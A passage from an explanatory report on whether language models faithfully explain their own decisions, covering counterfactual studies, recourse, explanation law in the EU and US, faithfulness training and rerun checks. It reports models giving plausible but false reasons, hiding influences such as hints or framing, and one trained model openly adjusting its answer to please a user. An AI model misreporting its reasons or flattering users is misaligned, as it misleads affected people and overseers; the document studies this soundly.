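| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
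| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The table shows how often each model found the smallest successful change when asked for it. With the simple request, the average was under 3%.

For the invented lender's applicant, the first kind of answer might be "You would have got the loan if you earned $100,000 and had no debt." That is true, but it doesn't help someone who is $3,000 short. The second kind might be "You would have got the loan if you earned $31,000." An applicant who believed this would earn the extra $1,000, reapply with a score of 32, and be refused again. In a summary of the study, Mayne gives the medical example of a doctor who prescribes drugs to lower a patient's blood pressure slightly because the model indicated that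 this would move the patient out of the high-risk group. If the model is wrong about its own prediction, the treatment won't have that effect, and a better explanation might have led to a different treatment.

To find the cause of these failures, the researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought. These compared distances correctly but never addressed whether the model itself would decide differently. They often described the decision as if it belonged to some other model that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't examine. Instructing the model to predict its own decisions at each step raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures. When the researchers reworded one model's income task 50 times, 91% of the suggestions that had originally failed did so under every wording. Poor arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 could always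 pick the nearest of four cases.

A newer study suggests that larger models do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models judge whether a film review was positive or whether one statement followed from another. The models then edited these short texts to reverse their own decisions. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across both tasks and both model families, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

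Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but the two studies are easier to reconcile than they look because they covered different ranges of model size and different tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues tested models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and most of the improvement came at the lower end. With the basic instructions, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters already succeeded 92% of the time on film reviews and 95% on the other task, compared with 94% on both at 72 billion. The smallest open model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion. In the film review task, a model can usually reverse its classification by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without identifying the exact point where the classification would change, but it has to identify that point to tell an applicant how much more they need to earn.

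Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the models first list the words that had caused their decision and then change only those. This made the explanations look better on each of two measures. It produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the edits that best matched the words people had marked as important in 15 of 20. But it didn't reliably make the edits better at changing the model's decision. They conclude that the extra step lowers faithfulness, but their figures are more mixed, since the step beat the basic instructions in 11 of the 20 comparisons. It lowered the success rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, including from 94% to 83% for the largest on film reviews. A company that judged these explanations by how sensible they looked might choose the version that was less accurate for its best model.

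Neither study included any of today's most capable models, and newer models may explain their own decisions more accurately. Either way, a company can check the advice before giving it to anyone by running the changed application through the model.

### Why accurate advice can still fail

Advice that passes this test when it is given can stop working before the applicant has followed it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that existing methods assume that the model stays the same and that nothing changes except through the applicant's own actions. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain that this is unrealistic for loans because lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. If the applicant takes a year to pay off $2,000 and the lender has meanwhile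 raised its threshold from 36 to 38, the lender will refuse the applicant again.

Wachter and colleagues would have the lender treat its advice as a promise, even if its model has since changed. This protects the applicant, but the lender would have to lend to people its current model rates as too risky, so it might give more cautious advice or none. The applicant also can't safely rely on the advice when applying to a different lender. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites research showing that a change that works with one model may not work with another equally good one.

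Factors can also interact in ways the advice doesn't mention. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and time in the current job. If it tells applicants only to raise their income, some will move to a better-paid job, which resets their time in the job to zero and may lead to another refusal. Others will wait for a raise, which improves both factors, and will need less extra income than the lender told them. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender considers time in a job has no reason to prefer one route to the other. Ustun and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest listing what must not change, or recommending a slightly larger change to leave a margin for error.

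People may also manage only part of what the lender recommends, a problem that *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) examines. With the invented lender, an applicant who raises their income from 30 to 31.5 is halfway to approval. With less predictable models, an applicant who stops short of the target or goes past it could end up worse off than before. Barocas and colleagues, for example, imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in a job but not those who have stayed five or more.

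A change that would lead the model to a better decision may still be impractical for a particular person. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of someone who can't work more shifts because of childcare duties but could easily use their credit card less. A lender that doesn't know about the children may recommend more shifts. Barocas and colleagues add the case of someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance and would be foolish to stay just to get a loan. To give suitable advice, the lender would have to learn about people's families, health and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control over their lives would require them to give up their privacy.

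The lender could instead offer several options and let applicants choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. But lenders have reasons to limit the number of options, since enough of them would reveal how the model works. A lender could also serve its own interests by telling an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning that a different change would get them a lower rate. The applicant would have no way of knowing about the second option.

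A more serious conflict arises over factors that nobody can change. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 8, which gives a score of 36, but the lender's model then subtracts 6 points because of their neighbourhood. If the applicant can't move, the best advice is to cut the debt to 6, which gives 60 − 18 − 6 = 36. This advice is accurate, but it hides the fact that someone with the same income and debt in another neighbourhood would already have the loan.

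Barocas and colleagues warn that advice of this kind may lead people to believe that a decision depended on things they control when it really depended on a characteristic such as race. The unrestricted search recommended that law students change their race, which was useless as advice but exposed the bias. Restricting the search gives people better advice but weaker evidence about bias. Even an unrestricted search can miss bias, because it describes only some of the factors a decision depends on. As Wachter and colleagues note, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect.

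### How people use the advice

Most of these methods have never been tested with their intended users. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21% of studies had tested a specific method with users and only 7% had compared methods. Upadhyay and colleagues put the number of proposed methods at more than 350.

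Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether naming a change helps people more than naming only the factors that counted. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each participant read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, with the goal of getting the student accepted in as few terms as possible. Some letters listed changes that would have led to acceptance, while others contained reason codes, which are lists of the factors that had mattered most. Participants also had a timetable of when the college offered each course, but the system that wrote the letters did not take the timetable into account.

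The two kinds of letter led to similar rates of acceptance. But when the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, students whose counsellors had read about specific changes got in later than those whose counsellors had read reason codes. Participants' comments suggest that this was because most of those with a specific recommendation concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with a list of factors more often weighed success against speed. A precise recommendation may discourage people from looking for a better plan.

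In two further experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues tried to improve on the reason codes. Adding how much each factor had counted made no significant difference. Suggesting two changes instead of one raised the acceptance rate above that of the reason codes, although students still got in later when the timetable worked against the advice. Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, including the first, where the codes did as well as the alternative or better. This is further evidence that a company shouldn't choose explanations by asking users which they prefer.

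The participants were planning for imaginary students, so they did not have to do the work or face the consequences of failure. The explanations also appear to have been accurate. An unfaithful reason code, such as one that lists time in a job when the model ignores it, would have led the counsellors to look for ways to improve a factor that made no difference.

Advice may be easier to use if it gives a range instead of a single target. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) recruited 252 people online to act as loan applicants. Some saw one set of figures that would have led to approval, and others saw ranges within which every combination would have succeeded. The participants then answered twelve questions about how the system would treat applications. Those who had seen ranges answered more accurately, felt they understood the system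 better and were more confident. Whether the explanation took the form of numbers, sentences or a chart had no significant effect on understanding.

For the invented lender's applicant, the range might be "an income of at least $33,000 and a debt of no more than $10,000". Someone who earns $34,000 can tell at once that their income qualifies. If the explanation said only "an income of $33,000", they would have to assume that earning more never hurts, which isn't true of every model. In this experiment, people who felt confident also tended to be right, so the ranges didn't simply make them overconfident. But the participants only answered questions about applications and didn't have to make any changes themselves, and their comments showed that many still wanted a justification for the decision.

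Explanations also affect whether people consider a decision fair. VanNostrand and colleagues summarise several experiments on this. Two, led by Schoeffer and Yurrita, found that people judged decisions fairest when the explanation gave both the important factors and the changes that would have helped. Another, by Binns and colleagues, found that naming such a change made decisions seem more just, but the kind of decision mattered more than the kind of explanation. A fourth, by van Berkel and colleagues, found that people judged decisions fairer when they read a summary of the data than when they saw the same kind of information in a chart.

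Higher ratings are welcome only if the decision deserves them. The applicant who loses 6 points for their neighbourhood might well find "cut your debt by $2,000" fair and helpful, and would then be less likely to object. But people might also be more willing to challenge a decision they understand, so such explanations could increase or reduce complaints. The experiments that measured perceived fairness do not settle this. Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately left challenges out of their study, assuming that applicants would accept the original decision and try again.

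Advice about what to change can still help someone challenge a decision, particularly when the lender has the facts wrong. If an applicant owes $8,000 but the lender recorded $10,000, a letter saying that a debt of $8,000 would have led to approval reveals the mistake. But if the lender instead got the applicant's income wrong, the same letter would give no hint of it.

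## What the law requires people to be told

A company that gives a customer the wrong reason for a decision may be breaking the law. The leading case in the European Union is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy.

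Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a simple explanation of her credit assessment. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. The information it provided, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this was unfaithful to the real assessment, which had implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

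CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the GDPR entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had ruled that producing a score can be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, an agency could argue that it only supplied a number and someone else made the decision.

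The court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so the explanation has to be faithful as well as intelligible. The court reached this result partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" suggest the information must be useful, while the English and German words can mean that it is easy to understand or that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

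An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and the value it assigned to CK for each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its system is complicated.

The court also suggested that the company might satisfy the requirement by telling CK how far different data would have changed the result. Such a statement could still leave out the 6 points that one applicant lost because of their neighbourhood. The judgment offers some protection against this, because people must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The applicant would learn that their address was used, but might not learn that they were refused the loan because of it.

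### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could give false explanations that nobody could check. The Court of Justice only partly answered this concern. CK can check her personal data under another part of the same right, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the real result differed from the one it gave her. But the judgment doesn't give her a general way to test whether the explanation is true.

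A regulator or court may be able to test the explanation for the customer. A company that withholds information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The EU Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

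An authority could recalculate an ordinary credit score from its formula. A language model's internal settings would be much less informative, so the authority would probably have to run altered versions of the application through the model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when a human makes the final decision. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

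Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. These include many systems used to judge job applicants, students, and people claiming public benefits or applying for credit. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would probably still have to rely on the GDPR.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules but left Article 86 unchanged. The amended text of *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right has formally applied since then, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A rejected applicant could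 reply that Annex III already lists them and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but didn't.

The company could also point to the European Union amendments. Under these, the Act applies to operators of most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exclude a hiring system that an employer installs today and leaves unchanged. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

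### Removed posts and ranked feeds

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a service that stores users' content must give the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the law or term it applied, any use of automation and how the user can challenge the decision. It must be easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible".

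This duty combines the three kinds of answer to "why?". The service must cite a rule and justify applying it, both of which a language model could do convincingly after the decision was made. But the service must also state the facts it relied on, which are part of the decision's cause. If a filter removed a post because of a single word, a well-argued paragraph about hate speech would not meet this part of the duty unless it also disclosed that the filter had relied on that word.

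Article 27 covers recommendations and requires much less detail. Online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must identify the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others and describe any options for changing them. A shopper might learn that past purchases count most, but not why a particular pair of headphones came first.

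### Credit denials in the United States

US federal law has particularly detailed rules on explaining credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to reasons. According to a Senate report quoted in a court opinion on law.co, requiring reasons is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to show applicants where their credit falls short.

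Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, covers what lenders must tell applicants. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it rejects the application, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. A statement such as "Your profile was not a strong match" surely wouldn't meet the requirement either.

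The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of these rules, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system must report the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. By contrast, GPT-4o mini gave a plausible but false reason when it wrote that a "critical" credit history had counted against applicants, although that history had helped them.

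The interpretation requires less explanation. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly, and it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. For the applicant with six problems, lender B's model deducted 12 points for each of two and 10 for each of the others. If the lender listed four reasons and the applicant fixed all four problems, the score would rise from 36 to at least 80, above the 65 needed. But the two reasons left out would have lowered the original score as much as two of those listed.

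Lenders also have some choice in how they select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified. Another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for credit history and 10 for debt. People who only just qualified average 7 and 22, so under the first method the main reason is debt, where the applicant is 12 points below average, compared with 2 for credit history. All applicants average 15 and 16, so under the second method the main reason is credit history, where the applicant is 10 points below average, compared with 6 for debt. Both notices would be accurate, but one would suggest working on debt first and the other on credit history.

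The CFPB used to have specific guidance on AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the regulator's sample checklist when the reasons on it don't fit. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

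Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in effect, and neither contains an exception for complex models. The circulars' main conclusions therefore still follow from the rules, but lenders may now expect the regulator to enforce them less strictly.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. So applicants who learn from an accurate notice that their neighbourhood counted against them may now be able to do less with that information under this regulation.

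### Colorado and California

Colorado and California have adopted rules that extend beyond credit. As of December 2026, both states' duties to explain automated decisions are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new act covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers, and a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Under the act, a person must receive a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days after an adverse outcome, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can also correct false data and request meaningful human review.

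The notice must also describe the decision and tell people how to request more information, including the system's name and the kinds of personal data it used, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But a description of the system's role doesn't necessarily include a reason. "A language model assessed your application and recommended rejection" describes the role accurately without explaining the recommendation. The repealed act would have required the principal reasons. How much of that requirement remains may depend on the state's attorney general, who must issue rules by 1 January clarifying the notice.

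The rules from California's privacy regulator took effect at the start of 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025) reports that businesses have until 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. People will be able to ask about the purpose and logic of the technology and the outcome in their own case. This right covers decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

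The California rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the definition quoted by the National Law Review. A company can avoid the rules by having someone review the output, but that person must know how to interpret it, weigh it against other information and have the authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

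That may lead to better decisions, but a rejected job applicant would lose the right to an explanation under these rules. The review may also be weaker than it looks if the reviewer reads the model's argument for its recommendation. In the experiment on false trust, people who read one-sided arguments accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

### A self-explanation as the legal notice

A language model that rejects a credit application can write a clear notice in seconds, but the lender would have difficulty showing that the notice is accurate. The methods the CFPB describes compare an applicant's points with other people's, and a lender may use another method only if it gives substantially similar results. A model that is only asked for its reasons does not make this comparison.

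Some self-explanations would clearly fail. The mortgage models sometimes cited employment history when they had no data on it, so they can't have considered that factor. A reason like "other" would also fail because it isn't specific.

Gemma's explanation of the vacation loan is harder to assess, because Regulation B doesn't clearly settle whether a factor that tips a close decision is a principal reason. A lender could defend the vacation as a principal reason and dismiss the applicant's tone as a minor factor. A notice might therefore be lawful without telling the applicant what made the difference. The lender would have no such defence if the model had counted the applicant's religion against them, because the law forbids discrimination on that basis whatever the notice cites.

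The EU standard raises a different problem, because a model's explanation may describe a procedure it didn't apply, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it wrote that it had carried the 1. A company can accurately report what data it gave a model, what instructions it added and whether anyone checked the result. The customer then knows which data the company used, but not the principles that turned those data into a refusal. The Court of Justice doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, so a company that can't explain those principles takes a legal risk by letting a language model decide alone.

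Companies can more easily satisfy Article 86 and the Colorado act truthfully, at least in describing the system's role. They know whether a model ranked candidates, recommended a rejection or made the decision, and don't need to ask it.

When a language model only drafts the notice for a scoring system's decision, the lender can check the draft against the scores. Regulation B allows a bare list of the right factors, which would carry less risk than a full letter but would be less useful to the applicant.

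### Who answers for a false reason

All of these laws place the duty on an organisation, not on the model.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | Who can enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that controls the data processing | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | National authorities |
| Digital Services Act | The online service | National regulators and, for the largest platforms, the European Commission |
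| Regulation B | The lender | Federal agencies and applicants, who can sue |
| Colorado act, from 2027 | The organisation using the system | The attorney general |
| California rules, from 2027 | The business using the system | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

A lender can't escape responsibility by blaming the company that built its model. Regulation B protects a lender when someone else delivers the notice, such as another lender that received the same application. But the CFPB limits this protection to lenders that supplied accurate information for the notice and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations. A lender that relies on a model's invented reasons doesn't meet the accuracy condition.

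Regulation B also excuses some inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, if the lender had procedures designed to avoid them. This might cover a rare software fault, but it would be a weak defence for a lender that sent out self-explanations without testing them, given how often studies have found such explanations to be wrong.

Colorado residents will have to rely on the state to enforce their right to a notice, because individuals can't sue under the act, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if it can be corrected and wasn't knowing or repeated. Someone who received a false reason might get a corrected notice months later, after the job or apartment had gone to someone else.

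### Refusals and recommendations outside the rules

Most of the chatbot refusals described earlier fall outside these laws. The person who asked how to kill a frozen program was not applying for a loan, a job or housing, and a refusal to answer one question rarely has effects serious enough for the GDPR. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act doesn't cover these refusals either, because it applies to restrictions on content that users provide, not to a model's refusal to write something. It might apply if a chatbot company suspended a user's account over stored content. A company may still break general consumer law by misleading its customers, but that is different from having a duty to give them reasons.

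The legal position changes when a company lets a chatbot make the decision. If an insurer's chatbot rejects a large claim on its own, the GDPR may entitle the customer to an explanation. If the chatbot only declines to discuss the claim, its message might look almost the same, but the customer can contact a member of staff instead.

Recommendations are also mostly outside the rules on individual decisions. California's list doesn't include shopping, and a suggested pair of headphones doesn't significantly affect anyone's life. Article 27 probably covers an assistant built into a large online marketplace, because the assistant helps determine which sellers' products customers see. The article is less likely to cover a shop that sells only its own stock, or a general chatbot answering a private question, because it applies to online platforms, which it defines as services that distribute their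 users' content to the public.

Paid recommendations are subject to stricter rules. EU consumer law bans companies from hiding that a seller paid for a higher place in search results. Wu and colleagues argue that US rules on deceptive advertising may also require disclosure. A flight-booking assistant may therefore have to disclose the airline's commission, but not that it recommended a more expensive flight because the customer seemed wealthy.

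## How to explain a decision without inventing reasons

If a booking assistant suggests a more expensive flight because a customer seems wealthy, the customer can't learn this unless someone first discovers it. Developers can train a model to report such influences, and companies can test each stated reason before passing it on. They can also use explicit rules to make the decision and base the explanation on those rules, or limit the explanation to what they know.

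### Training models to report influences

To train a model to explain its decisions faithfully, developers have to reward something they can measure, because nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful that the model could imitate. Researchers have tried several measures.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, count a model's chain of thought as faithful if it lets another AI model predict what the first would answer when the question is changed. They give the first model a question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and then the same question without the hint. The second model reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the first model's answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right.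 Training then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to correct predictions and less likely to produce the reasoning that didn't.

Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b revealed in its reasoning 12% of the hints that had changed its answers on one set of logic questions. After training, it revealed 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the cases where the hint had made no difference. The training doesn't stop a model from following hints. In one example, the user thought it was acceptable for a woman to have eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving. The trained model reasoned that it was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and sided with the user. Before training, it had given the same answer without mentioning the user's influence.

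The improvement carried over to kinds of hint that were absent from training and, in a smaller model, to three other sets of questions. Training helped much less with hints that argue against an answer. A score that combines hints caught with false alarms avoided rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, and from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary changes to a question, such as swapping "most" for "least". Predictions improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning.

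In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward an explanation for mentioning a factor if, and only if, that factor changed the decision. In their example, a model has to work out why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to wanting the credit, a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy, but if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. They measure success as the correlation between a factor's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

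Training raised the scores of two small models from close to 0 to as high as 0.664, and to as high as 0.691 on question sets not used in training. But learning to report one kind of influence helped little with reporting another. A Llama model trained to report inserted words scored 0.178 when the influence was a remark such as a teacher's opinion, and a Qwen model did not improve on such remarks.

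Learning to detect an influence also did not reliably lead the models to disclose it. When Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their decision, the models learned to do this, but their written explanations often still denied the influence.

Training can also change the decisions that a model is learning to explain. Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training began, which insertions mattered, so part of the gain could come from the models' decisions shifting towards those records. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that such records need to mostly match a model's current behaviour. In its test of one small model, explanations followed that behaviour only when about 70% or more of the training labels agreed with it.

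Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, prepared target explanations in advance. They hid each word of a short text in turn and measured how much less likely the model became to give its original answer:

Influence of a word = probability of the answer with the word − probability without it

Researchers trained models to explain an answer by listing the most influential word, redacting it, or replacing it with one that would reverse the answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". An explanation succeeded if making the edit changed the model's answer in a new session. This is the check that Madsen and colleagues used.

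On social media posts, the larger of two models' success rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for listing the word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redacting it and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. Models trained in one style often improved in the others. On new tasks, however, only the listing style improved consistently, by 4 to 7 percentage points for models trained on the posts. The targets were also far from perfect. Hiding the word the larger model was supposed to list changed its answer only 30.4% of the time, perhaps because many posts contain more than one word that would produce the same answer.

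*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that rewarding a model when its actions depended on its reasoning did not measurably improve faithfulness. The model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text contained. Results also varied more between repeated training runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards, which is a reason to distrust improvements seen in only one run.

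In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got broader results with a simpler task, training models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models got better at this on new conversations, on conversations from a different source, and on hints, which the training had not targeted. But a second model trained on the same records predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the training probably taught facts about the first model's habits rather than a way for it to observe itself. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations instead, the explanations helped weak AI observers but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

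The largest gains in disclosure were for influences that researchers had planted, and those gains shrank or disappeared when the kind of influence changed. A lender therefore can't assume that a model trained to disclose the use of hints will also disclose that an applicant's religion influenced its decision.

### Checking each reason before giving it

A company can avoid relying on the model's honesty by testing what it writes. The steps below, for an application that a model has rejected, draw on the methods of Karvonen and colleagues and of Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*

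1. Run the original application 30 times, each time in a new session, to see how often the model rejects it.
2. List the model's stated reasons and delete any that the application contradicts.
3. For each remaining reason, write a version of the application in which only that factor is different, and run it 30 times.
4. Make an irrelevant edit of similar length in the same place, and run that version 30 times too.
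5. Keep a reason only if changing it alters the decision much more often than the irrelevant edit does.

Karvonen and colleagues used such reruns to explain a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. In 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short piece of code that produces random numbers, the model gave the wrong range. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. This supports the explanation that the names misled the model.

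An investigation of this kind cost about $1.90 when Claude Opus 4.6 planned the experiments and checked the results, or about 90 cents with fewer runs and checks. Running the model under investigation cost extra. A lender could easily afford this for a mortgage, but the operator of a free chatbot probably could not afford it for every refusal. The cost rises steeply when the effect is small. Formal wording, for example, shifted Gemma's loan decisions by 4.4 percentage points on average. If a model approves an application about half the time, a lender would need roughly 2,000 runs of each version of the application to detect a shift of that size reliably.

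Rastogi's experiment shows why the second and fourth steps matter. Small open models answered quiz questions by choosing between candidates, mostly films or people, and explained why they had ruled one out. Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original choice, so the stated reason had made a difference in this case.

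In one group of three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The difference was not statistically significant in a second group of models, or when the first group chose among six candidates instead of four. The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the profile of the candidate the model had ruled out than to the profile of one it had not mentioned. A company that tested only the missing fact could mistake the effect of editing the ruled-out candidate's profile for proof that the model's stated reason was real.

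About 32% of the models' specific complaints were also false, because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. A company can catch these errors by searching the profile, without running the model again.

Reruns can remove false reasons from an explanation, but they don't reveal true ones that nobody tested. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found both false and missing reasons in leading models' explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increased probability in at least 92% of its explanations, although the increase changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Changing how a report framed the situation reversed between half and four-fifths of selected decisions, but the models acknowledged the framing in only 20% to 68% of cases. To find missing reasons, a company has to test factors that the model did not cite, such as tone, neighbourhood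 and religion.

### When several factors act together

Changing one factor at a time to find the reasons for a decision fails when either of two factors would have been enough. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has missed a payment or owes more than $10,000, and both are true of an applicant. Changing either factor alone leaves the rejection in place, so both reasons are wrongly ruled out and the applicant is given no explanation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a house struck by lightning during a grease fire. If either would have burned the house down, preventing only one would not have saved it, although both were causes.

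The same thing happens to a lesser degree when factors overlap. In *TempShap* (2026), a study of forecasting models, removing one factor at a time gave a pair of duplicates only about half the credit for their joint effect. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) adds that one factor can strengthen another, switch it on or reverse the direction of its effect. The result also depends on what replaces a factor, so changing the purpose of a loan from a vacation to home repairs can give a different result from leaving the purpose blank.

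Small factors can cause the opposite error. The applicant to lender B in the earlier example had six problems and scored 36, but needed 65. No single problem lowered the score by more than 12 points, so fixing any one of them would still lead to a refusal, and under the check none of the six would appear to matter.

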